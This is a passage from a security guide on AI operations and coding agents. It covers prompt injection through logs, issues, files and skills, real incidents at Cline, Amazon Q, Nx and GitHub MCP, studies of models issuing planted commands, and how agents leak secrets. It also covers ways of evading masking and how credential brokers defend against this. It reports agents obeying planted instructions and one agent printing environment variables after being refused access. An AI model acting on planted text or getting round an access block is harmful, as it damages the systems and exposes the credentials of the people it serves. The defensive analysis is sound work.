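2. Checkout rejects the code and writes an error to its log. The entry includes the rejected text, so that engineers can see what went wrong.
3. The outsider sends more bad requests until the error rate sets off an alert, which starts the coordinating agent.
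4. The coordinating agent reads the log, finds an explanation that fits the alert, and accepts it.
5. It tells the deployment agent to roll back checkout in production to version 35.
6. The deployment agent sends the command, the cluster restores version 35, and the outsider exploits the flaw.

Every check along the way passes, because each one confirms something true.

| Check | What it confirms |
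|---|---|
| The website accepts the request | Any customer may try a discount code |
| The log store accepts the entry | The entry comes from the real checkout service |
| The log store answers the coordinating agent | The agent's key allows it to read this log |
| The deployment agent accepts the message | The message comes from the real coordinating agent |
| The API server authenticates the request | The token belongs to the deployment agent |
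| The API server authorises the request | The deployment agent may change checkout's version |
| Admission control accepts the change | Version 35 is a genuine company release |

Authentication establishes who sent a request, so it does not stop these attacks, in which nobody impersonates anyone. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) states that a valid credential does not by itself establish which actions are authorised. Hartman writes in *Your AI Agent Is an Easily Confused Deputy* that an injected instruction can redirect an agent without triggering any traditional security control.

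If an engineer had started the job, passing along that engineer's identity would not help, because the engineer is also allowed to roll back checkout. A capability for rolling back checkout would help only if it specified the version.

An outsider can steer a deployment agent without contacting it directly, by planting text in a log that a coordinating agent reads. The coordinating agent restates the text in its own words and sends it as a short, ordinary instruction to the deployment agent, which normally follows the coordinating agent's instructions. A filter on the deployment agent's input would probably find nothing suspicious, because the outsider's original wording never reaches it. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists messages between agents as a separate route of attack and compares it to the confused deputy problem.

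### How often manipulated telemetry works

Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues, in *When AIOps Become “AI Oops”* (2026), automated this kind of attack and tried it on three demonstration applications: a social network, an online shop and a hotel-booking site. Their attacker starts with no knowledge of the target's internal workings and uses only its public interface. One program lists the pages and forms that accept input, and another sends malformed requests to them, putting the planted text in as many fields as possible. On the social network, 120 requests left the text in 29 items of telemetry (the logs, measurements and request records that operations agents read). More than 100 errors within a minute set off an alert, which started the agent.

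The planted text combined a plausible cause for the errors with a harmful remedy: adding a malicious software source, downgrading a service to a vulnerable version, or weakening a security setting. Pasquini and colleagues tested two agent designs with two models, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, and ran each of the 36 combinations five times. The agent chose the attacker's remedy in about 90% of the 180 trials. Downgrades succeeded most often, in 93% of their trials, probably because they most resemble a normal response to a fault.

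Pasquini and colleagues also tried ten standard injections, which openly tell the model to abandon its task, against the combination that had been easiest to attack. None succeeded, and in over half of the runs the agent recognised the text as malicious. A false diagnosis is harder for the agent to spot because its job is to find a diagnosis.

The 90% rate probably overstates the danger in a real incident. The applications had no genuine fault, so the planted explanation only had to account for errors that the attacker had caused. A trial also counted as a success if the agent proposed the attacker's remedy, even if nothing in the system changed. An engineer reviewing the proposal might have rejected it, but the agents made that harder by adding true details to the false diagnosis, such as the exact version of the server software.

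In *LogJack*, Shah (2026) tested eight newer models on 32 texts that each contained a harmful command, often disguised as a documented fix. Shah placed the texts in AWS logs, error reports and build output, and tested each model five times on each text. The test program intercepted any harmful commands before they ran. Shah also included ten harmless records as a control.

| Model | Issued the planted command (%) | Same, when told not to execute fixes (%) | Issued any dangerous command (%) | Issued any dangerous command, harmless records (%) |
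|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 86.2 | 30.0 | 99.4 | 44 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.8 | 1.9 | 88.1 | 2 |
| GPT-4o | 52.5 | 0.0 | 62.5 | 2 |
| Qwen3 Coder Next | 33.1 | 0.6 | 41.2 | 0 |
| Devstral 2 123B | 15.6 | 0.0 | 57.5 | 4 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 11.9 | 0.0 | 42.5 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.8 | 0.6 | 15.6 | 18 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 19.4 | 0 |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 never issued a planted command, but it issued some other dangerous command in 19.4% of attack trials and in none of the harmless ones. This suggests that the planted text influenced the model, even though it detected an injection in 71.9% of trials. Claude Opus 4.6 issued dangerous commands about as often without an attack as with one, so its rate is weaker evidence of such influence. In one case, Gemini 2.5 Pro removed a suspicious web address from a planted command and then issued the rest, which would have changed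 a production setting.

Telling the agent to report its findings without fixing anything brought the rate close to zero for every model except Llama. That instruction suits an agent that only diagnoses problems, but not one that has to roll back changes.

Microsoft's commercial filter for injected text flagged one of the 32 texts and Google's flagged none, though both detected the same texts when Shah removed the surrounding log format. Shah wrote all the attacks and did not test any production agent, and neither study covers models released after early April 2026. Newer models may resist these particular texts better, but the most resistant models in Shah's test still issued dangerous commands of their own.

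Pasquini and colleagues propose removing outsiders' text before the agent sees it. Before deployment, they send a unique marker word through the application's public inputs and record where it appears in the telemetry. A filter then replaces any text in those places with a neutral label, such as "User#12". None of their attacks succeeded against this filter. However, it protects only the places that the marker reached, and it would not suit tickets, because the agent needs to read the outsider's text in them.

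### Attacks through issues

*GitHub MCP Exploited* (May 2025), by the security company Invariant Labs, demonstrates an attack through a public GitHub issue. In the demonstration, a user had connected Claude 4 Opus, through GitHub's official MCP server, to a GitHub account with one public repository and several private ones. On the public repository, the researchers posted an issue containing instructions. When the user asked the agent to look at the open issues, it followed those instructions, read the private repositories and copied details into a public pull request (a proposed code change), including the user's salary and a plan to move to South America.

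The demonstration used an account set up for the purpose, so no real victim lost data. The attack exploited the breadth of the agent's access, not a bug in GitHub's server. Claude Desktop, the program that ran the agent, asks the user to confirm each tool call by default, but Invariant Labs notes that many users choose "Always Allow". According to Parkinson and colleagues, a token that could only read the public repository would have prevented the leak.

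In August 2025, GitHub (2025) announced a scan for secrets in tool calls that involve public repositories. The scan should catch a leaked access key, but presumably not personal data such as a salary.

The compromise of Cline, an open-source coding agent, was a real attack. On 21 December 2025, its developers set up an AI agent to sort incoming GitHub issues. Anyone with a GitHub account could start this agent by opening an issue. The issue's title went straight into the agent's prompt, and the agent could run shell commands. Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026) describes this as equivalent to giving every GitHub user shell access.

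The agent's GitHub token could read the code and write to issues, but could not change the code. However, the agent's workflow shared a cache, a store of reusable files, with the workflow that published nightly releases. An attacker could steer the agent into running code, flood the cache until GitHub removed the legitimate files, and put malicious ones in their place. The next nightly release would load those files and run them with access to the publishing secrets. Adnan Khan, the security researcher who found the flaw, reports in *Clinejection* that the nightly credentials could also publish production releases.

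Khan tested the injection only on a copy of the repository, where it worked every time. Khan reported the flaw on 1 January 2026, received no substantive reply, and published it on 9 February. Cline removed the agent within 30 minutes and began replacing its credentials, but deleted the wrong token for npm, the registry it uses to distribute its command-line program.

On 17 February, someone used the surviving token to publish an unauthorised version, which stayed up for about eight hours. It installed OpenClaw, a legitimate open-source program, on the computers of people who downloaded it. Cline says the attacker took no user data and delivered no malicious code.

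The token probably leaked through the issue-sorting agent. Khan found signs that someone had tampered with the cache between 31 January and 3 February, and considers the agent the most obvious way in, but could not confirm that the attacker used it.

### Attacks through files and packages

Coding agents routinely read project files, and some have run commands from those files without asking. In *Amazon Q Developer and Kiro* (2025), AWS acknowledges prompt injection flaws in two of its coding tools. An agent that accessed a malicious file during a chat session could run certain commands without the user's confirmation, and invisible characters could help hide the instructions.

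AWS's *CVE-2026-12957 and CVE-2026-12958* (2026) describes a related flaw in software behind Amazon Q. Once a user had opened a malicious project and marked it as trusted, the software could automatically run commands from the project's configuration files, without the attacker having to fool a model.

In July 2025, an attacker added malicious code to the Amazon Q Developer extension, which adds AWS's assistant to the code editor Visual Studio Code. According to AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025), the extension's build configuration contained a GitHub token with too much access. The attacker used the token to add the code to the extension's public repository, and version 1.84.0 automatically included it.

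AWSInsider's *Formatting Flaw Foils Attempted Prompt Injection on Amazon Q* (2025) reports that the planted prompt instructed Amazon Q to delete local files, storage buckets, servers and user identities. Johnivan (2025), in *Hacker Exposes Amazon Q Security Flaws Using Covert Code*, dates the change to 13 July and its release to 17 July, so nobody caught it in the four days between. AWS found that a syntax error had stopped the code from running and that customers had lost nothing, so they were protected by the attacker's mistake rather than by a security control.

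The attack on Nx, a popular tool for building software, caused losses. Socket's *Nx npm Packages Compromised in Supply Chain Attack Weaponizing AI CLI Tools* traces the attack to a flaw in an automated GitHub workflow, which the attacker exploited to steal a token for publishing Nx packages. According to Kurmi's *s1ngularity* (2025), malicious versions of the packages appeared on 26 August 2025 and remained available for just over five hours.

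Installing one of these packages ran a script that collected passwords, keys and tokens. The script also used AI command-line tools on the victim's machine, including Claude, Gemini and Amazon Q, to search for sensitive files. It then posted what it found in new public repositories under the victim's account. Datadog Security Labs' *Learnings from recent npm compromises* reports that more than 2,000 secrets leaked, and that the attackers used stolen GitHub tokens to make thousands of private repositories public.

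In the Nx attack, the attacker's script used AI agents as a flexible way to search the disk. The script was already running with the developer's permissions, so the agents were not how the attacker gained access. Better resistance to hidden instructions in documents would not necessarily stop this, because the script can instruct an agent directly, as a user would.

### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

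Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, warns that an attacker can steal data from an agent that has access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally. The agent in the GitHub demonstration had all three. Reading an issue, reading a private repository and opening a pull request are each normal actions, but together they leaked the data.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns a similar idea into a design rule. Within a single session, an agent should have no more than two of these properties:

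- **A:** It can process untrustworthy inputs.
- **B:** It can access sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** It can change state or communicate externally.

If a task requires all three, the agent should not act autonomously. A person must approve its actions, or the company must validate them in another reliable way.

Parkinson and colleagues add that the properties must stay attached to a session even after the agent gives up the permission involved. An agent that reads a poisoned log still has the planted line in its context after it loses access to the log.

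An operations agent usually needs all three properties. To fix checkout, it reads logs that customers can influence (A), works on a sensitive system (B) and changes which version is running (C). Without B, it would be confined to staging. Without C, it could diagnose the fault but would have to wait for an engineer to repair it. In Meta's example, a coding agent with production access gives up A by filtering out data from untrusted authors. Filtering by author wouldn't be enough for logs, because the real service writes each entry and the outsider supplies only part of it. Logs would need something like Pasquini and colleagues' filter.

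Dividing the work between two agents would not stop the attack on checkout, even though each agent would appear to follow the rule. The coordinating agent would read logs but change nothing (A and B), and the deployment agent would make changes but never read logs (B and C). The coordinating agent's message would still pass the outsider's remedy to the deployment agent. In Parkinson and colleagues' scheme, sub-agents inherit the properties of the session that started them, so the deployment agent would have all three.

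The Rule of Two therefore favours human approval for most production changes that an agent makes after reading logs or tickets. Meta acknowledges that users may confirm a warning without thinking, and that approval does not suit some background processes.

Willison's trifecta concerns data theft, so it doesn't cover an attack that only destroys data. The prompt planted in Amazon Q called for deletions, which require neither reading private data nor sending anything out. An agent that can't send data to an outsider lacks one part of the trifecta but could still delete every storage bucket it manages.

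The Rule of Two covers destructive actions because B includes access to sensitive systems and C includes any change of state. However, it depends on knowing which inputs to distrust. The Amazon Q prompt arrived in an official update, which most customers would have trusted. The rule also permits an agent to have both B and C if it reads only trusted text, but that agent could still delete a database by mistake, as happened at PocketOS. Meta says that the rule does not protect against agents' mistakes or excessive privileges.

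It can also be hard to tell whether an agent can communicate externally. Embrace The Red's *Amazon Q Developer* describes how the assistant could leak access keys through DNS requests, which computers send to find the numerical address behind a website's name. Amazon has since fixed this flaw, but a company that blocks an agent's web traffic may still allow DNS requests.

### When the attacker also uses an agent

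An attacker who has steered an agent may still need to take further steps, such as getting from Cline's issue-sorting workflow to its publishing secrets. AI agents can increasingly take these steps themselves. In a test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), models had to carry out a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network. Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps per attempt, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model.

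Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 39% of the hard challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 17% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any challenges in the most difficult category.

An alert security team could still cut off an intruder partway through an attack, but at Cline the exposed token remained valid for eight days after the company thought it had revoked it.

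## How secrets reach the model, the logs and the code

The unauthorised Cline release required one working npm token, and the agent at PocketOS deleted a database with a token it found in an unrelated file. Every extra copy of a secret gives an agent or an attacker another chance to use it. Agents make many copies because text that a model reads often also ends up in histories, logs and saved commands.

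In *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary*, Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues (2026) divide the path from a stored secret to lasting damage into five stages: introduction, propagation, trigger, execution and persistence. They work for Corvic AI, which sells a vault for such secrets. The stages organise known risks but do not measure how often each occurs.

### One database password in five stages

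Suppose the checkout service stores its orders in a PostgreSQL database and logs in with a password that lets it read and change them. Payments are failing, and an engineer asks a coding agent running on a laptop to check whether the missing orders reached the database.

| Stage | What happens | Copies of the password | Who can read them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Introduction | The engineer saves the password in a project file | The file on the laptop | Any program running under the engineer's account, including the agent |
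| Propagation | The agent reads the file and puts the password in a command | The model's context, a transcript, a settings file and perhaps the code repository | The model's host, programs on the laptop and everyone with access to the repository |
| Trigger | Planted text or a mistake leads the agent to repeat the password | A ticket, chat message or log entry | Everyone with access to that ticket, chat or log |
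| Execution | Someone logs in to the database with it | The intruder's own copy | The intruder and anyone the intruder gives it to |
| Persistence | The password keeps working | Backups, old logs and copies of the repository | Anyone who finds one, perhaps years later |

The password enters through a file called *.env*, where developers keep a project's local settings. Kenney and colleagues also list chat messages, prompt templates, source code and MCP server configurations as places where secrets enter. Radware's *The New .env* reports live keys in the instruction files for coding agents. Agents read these files at the start of every session, so a password in one of them reaches the model before the engineer asks for anything.

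When the agent opens *.env*, the runtime adds the file's contents, including any secrets, to the model's context and, unless the model runs locally, sends them to the company that hosts it. According to Anthropic's documentation, its coding agent, Claude Code, also saves anything that passes through a tool in a plaintext transcript on the laptop. Users can shorten how long Claude Code keeps transcripts or stop it from saving them, as Classmethod's *I investigated the storage location and retention period (cleanupPeriodDays) of Claude Code* explains.

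The agent then writes a command that includes the password and asks permission to run it. The engineer chooses "Yes, and don't ask again". *Claude Code speichert Passwörter in Freigaben* (Cornelißen, 2026) uses almost this example to show that Claude Code saves the whole command, including the password, in a settings file in the project folder. If someone commits that file to the repository, they also commit the password.

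In November 2026, the security company Apiiro published the results of a search of public GitHub repositories for these files. IT Post's *「次から聞かないで」で鍵まで保存。Claude Codeの設定ファイルから秘密情報2,539件、Apiiroが公表* (2026) reports that Apiiro examined 104,185 files and found 1,379 secrets in 1,122 of them. It found 2,539 secrets in 1,994 repositories when it also counted older versions of the code, shared settings and saved transcripts. Apiiro did not try the credentials, so some may no longer work. About 1% of the files held a secret, compared with one in ten of those larger than 8 KB, which belong to people who have approved many commands.

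Apiiro says Claude Code often committed the files by itself, but Boris Cherny of Anthropic's Claude Code team said the leaks came from files that people had created and committed by hand. He also said the team was looking into prevention. TechSpot's *Claude Code's "don't ask again" button is leaking passwords and API keys* (2026) explains that Claude Code normally adds the file to a list of files for git to ignore, but that this list is stored on one developer's machine and isn't shared with the repository.

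A prompt injection can cause a leak, but so can an ordinary mistake. *Agent Meltdowns* (2026) describes a test with no attacker, in which a user asked an agent for one value from a protected file. After the system refused access, the agent looked elsewhere and printed all its environment variables, including an API key that looked live. In the checkout case, the agent might paste its failed command into the incident ticket, where support staff could read the password.

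People also leak secrets outside code repositories. GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) attributes about 28% of secret leaks to collaboration tools and other such places. GitGuardian sells secret detection, so it has a commercial interest in reporting high numbers.

At the execution stage, an intruder logs in to the database after reading the ticket and gets the same access as checkout. The intruder can then read, change or delete orders and no longer needs the agent.

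The password keeps working until someone changes it in the database, even if the ticket is deleted or the agent's session ends. Companies often put off that change. When GitGuardian retested secrets it had confirmed as valid in 2022, nearly 70% still worked in January 2025 and more than 64% in January 2026.

One reason is that changing a secret can cause an outage. Suppose the shop stores the password directly in checkout's Kubernetes definition and changes it after releasing version 42. Rolling back to version 41 would restore the old password, and checkout could no longer log in.

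### Leak paths in infrastructure work

**Environment variables** are named values that a program receives when it starts. Companies often supply passwords this way to keep them out of the code. However, *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) notes that Claude Code passes the secrets in its environment to the commands and local tool servers it starts. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) adds that environment variables hold several services' secrets in one place and can be read without leaving a record of a file being opened. In *'I leaked secrets'*, Udinmwen (2026) describes a coding assistant that could not find its configuration file, read all of the computer's environment variables instead and leaked live passwords.

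**Local configuration files** often hold secrets for more than the current project. Cloud command-line tools and *kubectl* save login details in the user's home folder. An agent running under that user's account can usually read them, including those for production when its task is in staging.

**Terraform**, a HashiCorp tool, creates cloud systems from written descriptions. It records what it has created in a state file, compares that file with the description and produces a plan of the changes it will make. If Terraform sets up checkout's database, both the state file and the plan can contain the database password.

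According to HashiCorp's documentation, marking a Terraform value as "sensitive" hides it in command-line output and the web interface. The label does not remove the value from the plan or state files. HashiCorp's *Ephemeral values in Terraform* acknowledges that before version 1.11, Terraform always kept sensitive values in both. An agent that asks Terraform for the state in JSON gets the value in plain text.

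HashiCorp's *Use write-only arguments* describes a better option in newer versions of Terraform, which can pass a password to the database without storing it. Engineers have to rewrite their configurations to use it, and older copies of the state still contain the old password.

**Container definitions** specify which program Kubernetes runs and which environment variables it gives that program. A definition can contain a password itself or only the name of a secret that the cluster stores separately. If it contains the password, anyone allowed to view the definition can read it. Kubernetes also keeps earlier definitions for rollbacks, so a deployment agent that compares two versions may find a different password in each. Using the secret's name keeps the password out of the definition, but the running container still receives the real value, and an agent that can run commands inside the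 container can print it.

**Debug output** exposes a secret when a program prints its settings or includes them in an error message. For example, a failed login may produce an error containing the whole connection string, which includes the database's address, username and password. The password is then in the log, which the agent reads when it investigates the failure.

**The metadata address** on AWS and Google Cloud is a fixed network address that only the cloud machine itself can reach. A program that sends a request there receives temporary credentials for the machine's role without presenting a password. This avoids storing a key on disk, but an agent that can run commands on the machine can make the same request, and can repeat it when the credentials expire. AWS's newer version requires an additional request first, which blocks some attacks from outside but not an agent with a command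 line. A company can block the address, as Corvic AI did in the environment where Kenney and colleagues tested its vault.

### How a read-only role can lead to writing

A read-only role restricts the requests an agent makes to the cloud provider under that role, but not what the agent can do with the responses.

Suppose the coordinating agent only diagnoses faults, and its role can read storage buckets, container definitions and logs. It opens the Terraform state in one of the buckets, finds the database password and connects to the database. The database checks the username and password against its own list of accounts, without checking the agent's cloud role. The agent can therefore delete every order, even though its only requests to AWS were permitted reads.

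The agent also needs a network route to the database, and a company can block that route. But a secret that works over the public internet, such as a GitHub token or an AWS key, needs no special route.

Podala Narasimha advises excluding the cluster's stored secrets from read-only access, but the same password may also be in the Terraform state file, an old definition or a log. HashiCorp's *Sensitive Data in State* advises customers to treat the whole state file as sensitive if Terraform manages passwords or private keys. Encrypting the file does not solve this problem, because a storage service normally decrypts it for anyone with permission to read it.

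Secrets that a role can read also count toward its effective authority. Permission to read one state file counts as a single pair of action and resource, but if the file contains ten database passwords, the role can also read, write and delete data in ten databases. To judge whether a role is really read-only, a company has to know what is in the files and logs that the role can read.

### Secrets in agent skills

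A skill is a package of written instructions, often with scripts, that teaches an agent a task such as using a particular cloud service. Many agent programs run skills on the user's computer, with access to its files and environment variables. In *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied how skills leak secrets. On 12 February 2026 they copied the catalogue of SkillsMP, a public marketplace, and randomly sampled 17,022 of its 170,226 skills.

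The researchers first searched the skills' instructions and code for terms such as "token", and for code that passed a credential to a function that prints, saves or sends data. This left 3,156 skills, which they ran with Claude Code in an isolated container. The container held fake credentials with unique markers, so that the researchers could trace any leak. They ran each skill three times on an ordinary task and three times with hostile text in the material it read, such as a web page containing an instruction for the agent to output an API key.

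The tests flagged 1,427 skills, and three reviewers checked them by hand. The reviewers cleared 907 because sending the credential was a declared and necessary part of the skill's function. The other 520 skills, 3.1% of the sample, had 1,708 security issues. Carelessness explained the issues in 437 of these skills, and the other 83 were malicious.

| How the secret leaked | Issues | Skills affected |
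|---|---|---|
| Printed output and logs | 1,007 | 352 |
| Written into code, documentation or configuration | 249 | 107 |
| Passed in commands or web addresses | 110 | 77 |
| Left in temporary files, caches or command history | 5 | 5 |
| Malicious skills, all methods | 337 | 83 |

(A careless skill can appear in several rows.)

Printed output accounts for 73.5% of the careless issues and 59% of all issues. Developers often print a token while testing a script and forget to remove the line. This does little harm on the developer's own screen, but agent programs capture printed output and put it in the model's context. One skill for Google Workspace printed an access token and the refresh token used to obtain new ones.

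Chen and colleagues write that 466 of the 520 skills leaked secrets during normal execution, but this is hard to reconcile with their test results. In 237 skills, the leak appeared in at most one of the three ordinary runs and met the study's threshold only with the hostile text. The other 283 skills, or 1.7% of the sample, leaked repeatedly in ordinary use. But the study probably missed some leaks, because its code analysis could not follow a secret that a script copied to another variable before sending it. The sample covers skills of every kind, from web scraping to file management, so the rate for infrastructure skills may differ.

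After Chen and colleagues reported the problems, developers fixed 91.6% of the cases where they had written secrets into a skill. The same secrets remained in more than 50 forks, which are copies of a repository under other accounts. Deleting a secret from the original repository does not remove it from the forks, so the developer also has to revoke it.

About 72% of the skills with secrets written into them showed signs of AI assistance in their development history. Chen and colleagues suggest that AI coding tools spread this practice, but they do not report what share of skills without such secrets showed the same signs. That share may be just as high.

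### Secrets in public code and on compromised machines

In its 2026 figures, GitGuardian found secrets in 3.2% of public GitHub commits (saved sets of code changes) made with Claude Code's help, compared with 1.5% of all public commits.

The higher leak rate does not show that Claude Code caused the additional leaks. Commits made with an agent may be larger, come from less experienced developers or more often contain code that connects to services requiring a key. Any of these would raise the rate even if the agent wrote code as carefully as a person. GitGuardian cautions against reading the gap as a simple failure of the tool, since developers decide what to accept and publish. A fairer test would compare commits of similar size and purpose by the same developers, with and without the agent.

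GitGuardian counted 28.65 million new secrets in public commits during 2025, 34% more than the year before. The number of commits grew by 43%, so the number of secrets per commit fell by about 6%.

Configuration files for MCP servers contained 24,008 different secrets, of which 2,117 (8.8%) were valid. GitGuardian partly blames popular setup guides, which often include instructions to put keys directly into these files. PostgreSQL connection strings made up 14% of the valid secrets in GitGuardian's chart, but 14% of all the secrets in its text. Each of these strings can open a database, as checkout's password does.

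These figures cover public code, but infrastructure agents mostly read private code, where secrets are more common. GitGuardian found at least one secret in 32.2% of internal repositories, compared with 5.6% of public ones.

In November 2025, the Shai-Hulud 2 attack spread through compromised software packages, collected credentials from the machines that installed them and published what it found on GitHub. GitGuardian analysed the data from 6,943 machines and found 33,185 different secrets in 294,842 places, an average of about nine copies of each. It found more than ten secrets on 44% of the machines and more than 100 on 405 of them.

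Of the affected machines, 59% were build runners, the machines that run build pipelines, rather than personal computers. Cline's issue-sorting agent ran in this type of automated workflow. All the affected machines had installed a compromised package, so they are not a random sample, but they show how much an agent could find by searching the machine it runs on.

### Why instructions and masking fail

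A rule telling a model never to reveal a password can fail because it is text in the model's context, and a planted instruction or an urgent task can outweigh it. *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* describes a written rule against reading secrets as "a preference, not enforcement". Kenney and colleagues conclude that a model cannot be trusted to enforce secrecy.

An instruction not to reveal a password takes effect too late, even if the model follows it perfectly. By the time the model decides what to write, the runtime has already sent the password to the model's host and may have saved it in a transcript. The model can also keep the password out of every reply but still put it in a command, which Claude Code then saves with the engineer's approval.

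*Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) finds that prompting alone does not reliably change how models handle secrets in the code they write. It also notes a lack of benchmarks for leaks under realistic conditions, so there is no good estimate of how much careful prompting helps.

A masking program searches text for secrets and replaces them before the text reaches a log or the model. Chen and colleagues recommend masking for printed output, and it works well for secrets with a recognisable form, such as AWS keys whose identifiers start with "AKIA". But a database password can be any string. If checkout's password is "autumn-harbour", a program that looks for known patterns is unlikely to remove it.

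Claude Code has an optional setting that removes credentials from the environment of the programs it starts. According to the *Handbook*, the setting identifies credentials by their name or shape, leaves GitHub tokens in place and does not cover files. TechSpot reports that two popular secret scanners both missed 215 of roughly 1,100 cases in the settings files that Apiiro examined.

A company that knows its own passwords can mask those exact strings, such as "autumn-harbour". However, Kubernetes returns stored secrets in Base64, an encoding that anyone can reverse, so the masking program would also have to search for "YXV0dW1uLWhhcmJvdXI=". An attacker who can steer the agent could also evade the mask by asking for the password backwards or with a space after every letter.

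Masking also has to cover every route a secret can take. A repository scanner cannot find a password that appears only in a tool's output while the agent is running, but the model still reads it.

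## Keeping secrets out of the agent's reach

Masking and written rules are meant to contain a secret that the agent can already read. A company can instead use a credential broker, a trusted service that holds secrets and adds them to approved requests, so the agent can use a secret without reading it. Kenney and colleagues point out that this removes the introduction and propagation stages of a leak by design, since a secret that never enters the agent's environment leaves no copies there. The execution stage remains, because an agent without a password can still send a destructive request over a connection it is allowed to use.

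### A rollback through a broker

Suppose the shop moves the deployment agent into a sandbox (an isolated environment for running programs) and puts a broker between the sandbox and the cluster. The broker holds the cluster token, and the agent has only a connection named "production-cluster".

1. The agent names the connection and the request, which is to return checkout to version 41.
2. The broker identifies the agent from something the agent cannot alter, such as the sandbox that sent the request.
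3. The broker checks the destination and the method. The shop's rules let this agent read and update services on the production cluster, but not delete them.
4. The broker fetches the token and puts it in the request's header.
5. The broker confirms that it has reached the real API server, then sends the request.
6. The API server authenticates and authorises the request as usual, and replies.
7. The broker removes any copy of the token from the reply and passes the rest to the agent.

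| | Agent sees | Broker sees | Cluster sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credential | The connection's name or a placeholder | The real token | The real token |
| Caller | Its own identity | The agent and the account behind the token | The account behind the token |
| Request | Everything except the token | Everything | Everything |
| Reply | The filtered version | The original | The original |
| Reason for the rollback | The logs and the coordinating agent's message | Only what the request includes | Only what the request includes |

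Anthropic uses a broker of this kind, Agent Proxy, in Claude Tag, a product in public beta that lets Claude work in Slack channels. According to Anthropic's *security and data*, Claude's sandbox holds no credentials. When an outgoing request matches a credential rule, the proxy fetches the secret from a separate store and attaches it. Requests that match only the list of allowed hosts go out without a credential, and the proxy blocks all others. Administrators can restrict a credential to one host, one path or read-only methods.

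Many command-line programs read a key from an environment variable, so some brokers put a placeholder there. In OpenAI's hosted sandboxes, printing the variable shows only the placeholder, and a network proxy swaps in the real secret in outgoing requests. OpenAI uses one list of hosts that the sandbox can reach and another of hosts that may receive the secret. With only the first list, an agent could send the placeholder to any reachable server and the proxy would deliver the real secret.

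Anthropic's *Authenticate with vaults* recommends replacing the placeholder with the real credential only in request headers, because agents often assemble the request body from material they are reading. For example, planted text could persuade an agent to post its GitHub placeholder as a public comment. If the broker also replaces placeholders in the body, the comment will contain the real token. Anthropic's service replaces them in both headers and body unless the customer chooses otherwise.

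Placeholders do not work for AWS because each request contains a signature calculated from the secret key rather than the key itself. A signature calculated from a placeholder is invalid, so Anthropic's proxy removes it and signs the request again with the real key. NVIDIA's *AWS SigV4 Credential Signing* describes the same method for the company's agent sandboxes. OpenAI advises customers to keep such keys in their own application and give the agent a function to call.

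Brokers also differ in how they treat replies. *Tracekit Box* (Ghosh, 2026) describes an open-source sandbox whose proxy removes the secret from replies, both in its plain form and in several encodings, including Base64. The proxy issues its own certificates so that it can decrypt replies, and these certificates are valid only for the hosts that receive secrets. Anthropic's vault service replaces placeholders only in outgoing requests, so if a program exchanges its secret for a session token, the token arrives in the sandbox in readable form.

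### Four arrangements compared

A broker at the network boundary is one of four common arrangements.

| Arrangement | Where the reusable secret is | What a hijacked agent gains | Isolation needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret in the agent's environment | In the agent's variables or files | The secret | No isolation hides it; outbound limits restrict where the agent can send it |
| Secret held only by the tool server | In the tool server's container | Every operation that the tool offers | Separate containers for the agent and each tool server |
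| Broker at the network boundary | In a store outside the sandbox | Every request that the rules permit | A sandbox whose only way out is through the broker |
| Workload identity | No stored cloud key, though the identity's issuer has a signing key | A short-lived credential, or only the requests it permits if a broker holds it | Blocked metadata addresses and an exchange outside the sandbox |

Keeping secrets in the agent's environment is the simplest arrangement but the least secure. Anthropic's hosted agent service originally ran Claude's code in the same container as the credentials. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* explains that a prompt injection therefore only had to get Claude to read its own environment. Narrower tokens would have limited the damage, but Anthropic thought this relied on assumptions about what Claude couldn't do with a limited token, even as its models became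 more capable. It instead moved the tokens out of the sandbox where the code ran.

*Caging the Agents* (Maiti, 2026) describes a healthcare technology company with nine agents in production. One agent's shell start-up file contained 12 API keys, including a GitHub token and AWS credentials. Another agent's credentials were all in a file that any program on that agent's machine could read.

Tool servers can hold the secrets instead. *Agyn* (Benkovich and Valkov, 2026) describes an open-source platform that runs agents on Kubernetes this way. The agent and each MCP server run in separate containers, which have their own files and processes and share only a local network interface. Agyn gives each secret only to the container that needs it, usually an MCP server's and never the agent's. If the shop connected an agent to GitHub and to its log store, neither the agent nor a compromised log server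 could read the GitHub token.

Agyn also gives each agent its own certificate when it starts and deletes it when the agent stops, by default after five idle minutes. Services check the certificate when a connection opens, and each agent can reach only the services a policy permits.

Benkovich and Valkov conclude that even a compromised model cannot leak credentials, but they describe a design and do not report testing it against attacks. The conclusion also depends on the tool servers, because a server that runs any command it receives or includes its settings in error messages can still reveal its secret to the agent. It also depends on keeping the agent and the tool servers in separate containers. On a laptop, a local tool server usually runs under the same user account as the agent, so the agent can often read the server's configuration file.

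Keeping secrets in a tool server protects only the calls that pass through that tool, while a broker at the network boundary also covers commands the agent writes itself. Maiti combines the two by placing a proxy in a container next to each agent. The proxy holds all the agent's keys and limits the destination, size and rate of its requests. An attacker who takes over the agent can use the proxy but cannot copy the keys.

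### Workload identity without a stored key

A broker that stores long-lived keys can still leak them, but workload identity removes the need to store a cloud key. The platform that runs a program issues a signed document stating the program's identity, and the program, or a broker acting for it, exchanges that document for short-lived credentials. OpenID Connect, a standard for signed identity statements, lets one organisation accept identities issued by another, which is called federation.

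Claude Tag can use OpenID Connect to assume a role in a customer's AWS account. The customer must first register Anthropic in AWS as an identity provider and write a trust policy that specifies who may assume the role.

1. Claude sends a request for an AWS service, which reaches Agent Proxy.
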